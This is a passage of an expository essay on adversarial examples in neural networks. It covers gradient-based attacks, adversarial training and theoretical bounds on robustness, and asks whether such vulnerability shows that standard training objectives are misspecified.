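# Does adversarial vulnerability show that a learning paradigm is fundamentally misspecified?

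## What adversarial examples are and what a misspecified learning paradigm would be

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err where a competent person would not. Typically, a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, labels a photograph correctly. Someone then changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the network gives a different label, often with high confidence. Language models and programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level have comparable weaknesses. More than a decade of work on defences has reduced the problem in image classifiers without removing it, and researchers still disagree about what it shows. Some conclude that the standard way of training networks produces the wrong thing. Others attribute the problem to a repairable flaw, a shortage of data, or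 a limit that applies to any learner.

The term "adversarial examples" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a random set of photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly, and for each one they found a tiny change that made the network label it "ostrich". The altered pictures look the same as the originals. Over 64 examples the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

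Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise until the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large, chosen by their search, reduced accuracy to zero.

They also expected the exact perturbation to be an accident of one training run, but perturbations made for one network could also fool others. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When scaled up by about 40%, they fooled it 43% of the time, while random noise of the same size caused errors 2.7% of the time. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified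 98% of the scaled-up examples. This property, called transfer, matters for what follows because two networks trained on different images are unlikely to share a purely accidental fault.

### How an attack works and how to score it

Attacks use the same tool as training. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ labels the input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. During training, a program computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient) and nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it. An attacker holds the weights still, computes how the loss would change if each pixel moved slightly, and nudges the pixels in the direction that raises it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes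 one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the model's loss more. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance from the original. Attackers usually repeat it from several random starting points.

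Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps can be enough by considering a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by $\varepsilon m n$. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the total moves by about $96m$. Each change is too small to see, but they all push the total in the same direction. If their signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and for weights of similar size the total would typically move by less than $2m$. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave nearly enough like linear models for the same thing to happen, partly because designers make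 them that way so that they are easy to train.

Measuring how vulnerable a network is requires a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change, and usually what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a threat model, claims for a defence are often impossible to falsify or trivially false. The most common assumption about knowledge is "white-box" access, in which the attacker sees the weights and the defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated norm, which is a rule for turning many pixel changes into one number. Under the $L_\infty$ norm only the largest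 single change counts, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to eight brightness steps. That is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. Nobody can check every permitted perturbation, so the figure is an upper estimate that a better attack may lower. Evaluators therefore want adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test. Many published defences looked strong only until someone built one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a conventionally trained network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

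Each of these percentages applies only to the threat model under which it was measured. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across different attackers and aims. A figure for imperceptible pixel changes is not directly comparable to one for losing positions in Go.

### Two training objectives

Standard training fits a network by gradient descent so as to minimise the average loss on examples from one distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the process that produces images and their labels:

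$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, a second objective takes its place. For each example, let an adversary choose the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$, and minimise the average of those worst losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

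Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum by attacking each training batch of images, and the outer minimum by fitting the network to the attacked versions.

The first objective rewards any pattern that helps predict the label on typical inputs. Suppose a faint texture accompanies cats 95% of the time, and a change within the budget can erase it or turn it into the texture that accompanies dogs. Relying on that texture lowers the loss under the first objective but raises it under the second, because the adversary reverses the texture every time. The first objective also gives practically no weight to inputs that the distribution almost never produces, such as images with carefully aligned pixel changes, so a network can have excellent average loss while giving absurd outputs on all of them. A near-zero loss under the second objective means that, for all but a vanishing fraction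 of examples from $\mathcal{D}$, no perturbation in $S$ fools the network.

To give that guarantee, the second objective assumes that everything within $S$ of a cat picture is still a cat picture. No set of labelled photographs contains this fact, so a person has to supply it. Mądry and colleagues intend $S$ to capture which images look alike to people. They use the $L_\infty$ ball as a workable stand-in and call for fuller notions of similarity. So the second objective can fall short too, since a network could satisfy it perfectly at 8/255 and still fail when someone rotates the picture.

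### What the data leave open

Any finite set of examples is compatible with many rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy data set in which each kind of object always appears in its own part of the image. A network trained on it sorts the images by location, and its accuracy falls to chance once location no longer predicts the kind of object. The designers intended the network to use shape, but both rules fit the training data equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit equally well. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of this bias, including the architecture, such as a convolutional network's built-in focus on neighbouring pixels, and softer influences, such as altered copies of the training images.

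Where the inductive bias does not settle the matter either, the outcome depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They argue that identically trained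 models should share the same defects if the training task conflicts with what people want, but should have different defects if the task only leaves the answer open. In a simplified mathematical model, they found a small shift in the inputs that tripled the error of the network it targeted but hardly affected an independently drawn network with the same test error. Adversarial examples for real image classifiers do transfer between models to a considerable degree, so underspecification in this pure form cannot fully explain them.

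### The argument

The case for misspecification runs as follows.

1. Adversarial vulnerability persists across architectures, data sets, scale and attempts at repair.
2. The best explanation is that trained models have learned something other than the intended concept.
3. The difference between what they learned and what people intended comes from the learning paradigm itself.
4. Therefore the paradigm is misspecified.

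A learning paradigm here is the combination of objective, data source, model family and optimiser. For Go programs, it is reinforcement learning from self-play, combined with search. A paradigm is misspecified if doing well by its own measure does not produce the behaviour people want, even with more data and compute. If ordinary training on ten times as many photographs made networks robust, the problem would have been too little data, and standard training would not be misspecified.

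The first premise is well documented, though its scale is the part most open to dispute. It has some support from outside ordinary classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues point out that CLIP, which was trained to match images with text rather than to sort images into a fixed list of classes, is also vulnerable.

The second premise appeared almost from the beginning. Goodfellow and colleagues compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on naturally occurring data but exposed as fake at points where such data rarely occur. This premise is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how it compares with rival explanations, and that is unsettled. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on the mechanism. They list phenomena that any explanation should cover, including the presence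 of adversarial examples in essentially all networks, their transfer between models, and the extra computation and lower accuracy on ordinary images that come with adversarial training. The mere existence of adversarial examples is easy to explain. Gorton and Lewis propose superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, slightly on typical inputs and badly when an attacker activates many of them together. If so, a network might well hold the intended concept but store it in a way that leaves it open to interference.

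The third premise seems the most open to objection, although in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call vulnerability a fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm. A failure that survives every variation shows only that its cause is something the variations share. Most of the networks studied minimize some form of average loss, learn from collected examples and use some form of gradient descent. They also have to classify the same world. If high-dimensional problems make every learner vulnerable, the failure would persist across these networks even though the paradigm was not at fault.

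Accepting all three premises does not establish what is misspecified. The training objective can be misspecified even if the model family is not, just as a driving test held only in dry weather may pass people who cannot handle ice but could learn to. Goodfellow and colleagues make this point with the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent a very wide class of functions as closely as one likes, including functions that resist small perturbations. A purely linear classifier cannot do this, because it cannot stay constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs. So deep networks can represent robust solutions, but standard training does not specify that the solution be robust.

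The theorem does not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the solution. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes considerably more capacity than classifying ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues defend deep networks but concede at the end that the model families in use may be "intrinsically flawed", since what makes them easy to optimise also makes them easy to mislead. Whether the objective or the model family is wrong matters a good deal in practice, because a wrong objective calls for a different loss function, whereas a wrong model family might mean starting again.

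### Five diagnoses

There are five competing explanations for the vulnerability. They can be true together, or true of different adversarial examples, so an observation helps distinguish them when only one of them predicts it.

If the objective is wrong, changing only the objective, with the same images, architecture and optimiser, should produce robustness. An early MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues is consistent with this. Their network misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples after standard training and 17.9% after training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. However, the attack was weak by later standards, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the objective, because adversarial training also adds inputs that the network would otherwise never receive.

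Another diagnosis is that networks fail because their training data includes too little of the relevant kind of input. If so, adding relevant data should fix the failures even if the objective remains average loss. This diagnosis differs from the previous one only if the data is collected or generated without using the network's weaknesses, which rules out images that an attacker has computed against the network in training. Goodfellow and colleagues also ran a crude version of this test. They trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, which covers the neighbourhood of each image without aiming at the worst points. Error rates on adversarial examples stayed between 86% and 91%. Random noise is a poor substitute for new photographs, so the result counts against only the crudest version of the diagnosis.

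The third diagnosis, wrong inductive bias, is that the model family contains robust solutions with equally low average loss, but training does not find them. Evidence for this would be that robustness changes when someone alters the architecture, the starting weights or the optimiser but keeps the data and the average-loss objective the same.

A repairable defect is a more local problem, an irregularity in one trained network's decision boundary that reflects neither the data nor the task. Such a defect should not transfer to independently trained models. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that adversarial examples of this kind exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found that how common they are depends on the perturbation budget. The study attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured how far each successful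 perturbation moved the outputs of four other networks, identical except for the random seed. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks barely changed the other networks' outputs. At 8/255, only 0.2% fell into this group. The defects also proved at least partly repairable. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change, raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255, accuracy stayed below 1%. Local defects therefore account for hardly any of the failures at 8/255, the budget on which most of the literature reports. Transfer shows that networks share a weakness, but networks of one design trained on the same images could share a weakness that comes from the design.

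The last diagnosis is that the limit is unavoidable, so any classifier of comparable accuracy, however it was built, would have adversarial examples within a comparable budget. This is the only one of the five diagnoses that a single counterexample can refute, and human vision is the obvious candidate. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are nowhere near as robust as people, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. The second claim is safer because nobody can compute a gradient through a human visual system, so people have never faced the white-box attacks that fool networks.

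## Proofs about the limits of any classifier

Several groups have used the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions to try to prove that no classifier could resist small perturbations. Their theorems hold for the kind of data they describe, but researchers disagree about whether photographs are that kind of data.

### Concentration of measure

If one hemisphere of a globe of radius 1 is red, the red half plus a border 0.05 wide covers 52.5% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a small colour photograph, the red half and its border cover more than 98%.

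This is because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, each is typically around 1/√3072, or 0.018, in size. Suppose the red half consists of the points whose first coordinate is positive. A point outside it has a negative first coordinate, but one that is nearly always close to zero, so a short step moves the point into the red half.

Painting a different half does not help. The oldest isoperimetric inequality, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, concerns areas in the plane, where a disc gains the least from a thin border. On a sphere, among regions that cover half the surface, a half-sphere gains the least, so any other region of that size, however scattered, gains at least as much. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this to bound the share of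 an $n$-dimensional sphere that lies within $\varepsilon$ of any region covering at least half of it:

$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\Big)$$

The part left over shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. For a classifier, let the red region be every point it doesn't label "cat". If that region covers at least half the space, almost every point is within a short step of a label other than "cat", whatever the shape of the boundary or the method that produced it.

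### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on a problem they could analyse completely. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million new ones and found no errors. They then searched for errors by moving points along the sphere, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

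They proved that if a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only roughly doubles it. Three very different architectures came close to the limit, so on this problem their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

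The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, however, and measuring the distance from the centre solves this problem perfectly. Gilmer and colleagues built a simple network that can represent this solution. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, which must all fall within a known range for the network to classify every point correctly. The network found a perfect solution when it was trained on an unlimited supply of points. After training on a million, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet more than half its coefficients were out of range, and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another construction that is nearly perfect on the same data under attack.

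Gilmer and colleagues also started the simple network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. The network already had a solution without errors, so geometry did not force this outcome. Training moved the network away from that solution because doing so lowered the average loss.

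### The bound for images

Shafahi and colleagues removed the condition that the classifier must make errors. They treat an image with $n$ values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. Each class has a probability density, and $U$ is its highest value. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With at least the following probability, a random example of that class is either already wrong or has an adversarial example within $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$, where the $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

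$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The published statement has $2\pi$ in the exponent, but the proof supports only $\pi$. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects the error.

With $U=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the fraction is $0.0432/6.28$, or about 0.007, so at least 99.3% of examples are vulnerable, whatever the training method. In a small colour photograph, a change of size 1, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by less than five brightness steps. But $U=1$ means the class is spread evenly over every possible image, and nearly all of those look like television static.

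If $U$ is $10^{100}$, the bound reaches one half only at a budget of about 8.5, or 39 brightness steps per value, which anyone would notice. In 3,072 dimensions, a class has a density of $10^{100}$ if it spreads evenly over 93% of each value's range. Any real class of photographs is far more tightly packed, because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

The choice of norm also matters. At the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even when $U=1$. Shafahi and colleagues show that some regions of the cube nearly match this weak bound, so its weakness is not just the result of a loose proof.

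### How tightly packed real images are

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability into a volume that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. The reason is that high-dimensional regions have nearly all their volume close to the edge. If the outer 1% of the radius is removed from a ball in 3,072 dimensions, only about $4\times10^{-14}$ of its volume remains. The region a classifier labels "cat" also loses nearly all its volume when every point within $\varepsilon$ of its edge is removed, and the cats that it classifies robustly must lie in what remains.

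A robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and the regions, except for a little overlap, are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The classifier labels everything within $\varepsilon$ of the cat region "cat", and does the same for the other classes. A small volume alone is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same one. Pal and colleagues call data with small, separated class regions "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, an almost opposite property.

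Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then estimated how localised real images are. They drew the smallest box they could around each class in three collections (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures), aligning it with the directions in which the images vary most. For vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to a volume of about $10^{-1067}$, which implies a density of at least $10^{1067}$. With a density that high, Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing until the budget reaches about 28. A plain grey square is never more than 27.7 away from any photograph, so an attacker with that budget could replace the whole photograph with one.

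The measurement is rough because the team flipped, cropped and filtered each original dozens of times to get enough images, and because a box around a sample can miss part of the true class. But the estimate would have to be wrong by more than a thousand orders of magnitude for the theorem to give a meaningful limit at ordinary perturbation sizes.

Shafahi and colleagues recognized that if images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, the density is infinite and the bound is vacuous. They suggest first adding slight noise to every pixel, which thickens the surface and makes the density finite. The theorem then applies, but the density can still be extremely high, so the bound may not be useful.

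So the theorem does not explain why real classifiers fail, but dimension plainly has something to do with it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to several sizes, trained separate networks at each size and attacked them. As the image size increased from 64 by 64 pixels to 400 by 400, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell about sixfold for food images and more than twentyfold for AI-generated ones. They leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

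An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the networks are at least partly responsible. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged if the budget grows in proportion to the image's width. Yet networks with standard training became far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. The tolerance of adversarially trained networks doubled each time the width doubled, as the theorem predicts, so the extra fragility came from standard training rather than the number of dimensions.

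Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and nearly the same number of dimensions, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. They attribute part of this to a difference in the limits, because more varied images are less tightly packed. That is plausible, but nobody can compute the limit for CIFAR-10, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the limit rather than to CIFAR-10 being harder to learn.

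### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Pal and colleagues required distance between classes as well as small volume. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured that distance in four standard image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they found the nearest image with a different label, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value.

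| Collection | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out a handful of noisy or duplicate images. Every distance is more than twice the usual budget, which is the condition a short proof requires. Suppose all cats are at least $2r$ from everything else, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. Moving a cat picture by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from the other classes, so its label cannot change. This classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and its underlying function changes gradually. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy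 and robustness is not inherent in these tasks.

The proof is sound, but the measurements support it less than they seem to, because points in high dimensions are far apart whatever their labels. Gilmer and colleagues' 10,000 random points all came from one sphere, and no two were closer than 1.25. If those points were labelled by coin toss, the two "classes" would look well separated even though they overlap completely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is about all possible images in each class, while they measured only samples, and that curated benchmarks may leave out the hard cases. Building the classifier in the proof would also require knowing every possible cat picture.

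Real training falls well short of that. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network resisted attack on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for most of the methods they tried, but a large gap remained on CIFAR-10.

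### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which robustness and accuracy conflict. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean very slightly on the label's side of zero.

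Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label. The sign of any one feature matches the label 50.8% of the time. The average of all the features also has a mean of 0.02, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. This puts the mean two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time.

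Now suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.04. No single change stands out, because 0.04 is a twenty-fifth of a weak feature's standard deviation. But together the changes move the mean of the weak features' average from 0.02 to −0.02, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%, because that feature is always +1 or −1 and a change of 0.04 cannot reverse its sign.

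A learner that minimises ordinary error will instead combine all the features, weighting each by the evidence it carries. In this example, the best possible combination is right 99.2% of the time on ordinary inputs and 9.8% of the time under the same attack. Giving up about four points of ordinary accuracy would have gained 85 points of robust accuracy, but average loss on ordinary inputs does not measure robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove more generally that when the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with ordinary error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$, so a classifier with ordinary accuracy above 99% cannot have robust accuracy above 19%.

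More data would not help, because these figures already assume perfect knowledge of the distribution, but a different objective would. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak features are at least twice as strong as in the example, a linear classifier trained on average loss exceeds 99% ordinary accuracy but falls below 1% under attack. A linear classifier trained on worst-case loss relies on the strong feature and gets that feature's accuracy with or without an attack. Because the two classifiers differ only in their objective, this is a very clear case of a wrong objective. It also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since any network trained on average loss would rely on the same weak features and fail under the same shift.

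But Tsipras and colleagues chose the distribution to have this property. It also has an unavoidable limit, since no classifier for it can exceed 99% on both measures. Yang and colleagues object that its classes overlap, whereas image classes appear to be separated. The overlap arises because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the bell curves extend indefinitely. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that even if some benchmark has a perfect and robust classifier, current models may get their accuracy from brittle features and would lose accuracy if training removed those features.

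After the attack, the weak features actually favour the wrong label. Calling the result an error depends on the rule that a shift of 0.04 never changes the true class, and here too a person has to supply that rule.

### The price in examples and parameters

Robust learning can also require more data even where no conflict exists. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two bell-shaped clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin. At the chosen spread, one labelled example is enough to classify new points well, but learning to resist $L_\infty$ attacks takes a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. For 3,072 dimensions, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) also work through the derivation.

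With one example, a learner's estimate of where the clouds lie is mostly noise in each coordinate. This noise largely cancels across coordinates on an ordinary new point, but an attacker can make it add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear classifiers. Only more examples can average the noise away. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a related result for a family of problems that always have a perfectly robust classifier. Ordinary learning is easy on these problems, but robust learning needs more data.

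This result is not a general law. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning asks how many examples are enough for any distribution, so the hardest distribution determines the number. For linear classifiers that number grows in proportion to $d$, and $\sqrt{d}$ is well within it. The two results are consistent because ordinary learning needs unusually few examples on Schmidt and colleagues' problem, while robust learning needs more. If photographs resemble that problem in this respect, a data set large enough for ordinary accuracy could be far too small for robustness.

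Model size has its own bound. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions that fit their training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters, the result is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

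$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model needs only about $n$ parameters to memorise $n$ labels, but about $nd$ to memorise them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For the 60,000 MNIST images, with 784 pixels each, $nd$ is roughly 47 million parameters.

The proof again uses concentration of measure. On suitable data, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Any one smooth function therefore has a chance of about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants, of matching $n$ noisy labels. A model family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to match the labels.

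The law of robustness assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits the training data more closely than the noise would justify. The model's parameters must be bounded, and small changes in them must have limited effects. The inputs must obey isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of them rarely stray far from their average, or be a mixture of groups that each obey it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions without the isoperimetry condition, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the argument from numerical predictions to classifiers. The bound is also weak in absolute terms. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the original with a factor of 1/512 in front. For images with 3,072 values and as many parameters as examples, that gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about 0.1, which is too low to rule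 out a robust model. The law is more informative about how the bound scales, which is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks need extra capacity. It also gives only a necessary condition, since a network with enough parameters may still end up with a jagged fit, depending on which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

### How far the unavoidable limit reaches

Every classification problem has some perturbation budget at which no classifier can succeed, because a large enough change turns a cat into a dog. A proof that this budget is no larger than the ones that fool networks today would excuse standard training, but nobody has one for photographs. The available estimates suggest that the budget is larger. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An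 ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error had its nearest mistakes at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry allows far more robustness at about the same accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite calculations for standard data sets that put the unavoidable robust error at zero for typical budgets, though these share the weakness of judging whole classes from samples. Human vision is the other standard piece of evidence that robust classifiers exist.

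A limit on all classifiers may still explain part of the failure, particularly for varied images such as those in CIFAR-10 and for the last few points of accuracy, where the only remaining clues may be fragile. The sample-size and model-size results raise a different problem for the claim of misspecification, because today's networks may fail partly for lack of data and compute. But minimizing average loss would still fail in cases like Tsipras and colleagues' example, where it favors the fragile classifier even with unlimited data.

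## Proofs about which solutions gradient descent selects

In some problems, a fragile network and a robust one both classify almost every input correctly, and both can bring the average loss arbitrarily close to zero. Minimising average loss therefore does not always favour the fragile network, and which one training finds depends on inductive bias.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up, on logistic regression. This linear classifier converts a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability. It told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Each image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, can shift the sum by 196 times the average size of a weight. This attack raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read the digits.

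For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the distance from an input $x$ to the decision boundary has an exact formula in each norm:

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}\ \text{ in the } L_2 \text{ norm},\qquad \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}\ \text{ in the } L_\infty \text{ norm}$$

Here $\|w\|_2$ is the length of the weight vector and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If all 784 weights have absolute value $m$, the first denominator is $28m$ and the second is $784m$. A classifier can therefore misclassify an image after a slight change to every pixel, even if the original image is far from the decision boundary in straight-line distance.

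A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so deep networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line between two inputs. In its experiments, an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network was markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This rules out the literal version of the linear explanation, which requires both images to lie on the same piece. Small changes could still add up, because a function can cross many pieces while changing steadily overall.

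### What gradient descent maximises

The logistic loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-q})$, where $q$ is the network's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss never reaches zero, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs keep lowering it. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction settles. For a linear classifier, that direction is the one with the largest margin, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This also makes the classifier as robust on those examples as a linear classifier can be, at least to changes measured by straight-line distance.

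For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved a related result about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. If such a network gets every training example right at some point, its weights $\theta$ then approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

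$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

The aim is to find the smallest weights that give every example an output $\Phi$ of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The first-order (KKT) conditions extend the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum to problems with constraints. A network can satisfy them without being the best solution.

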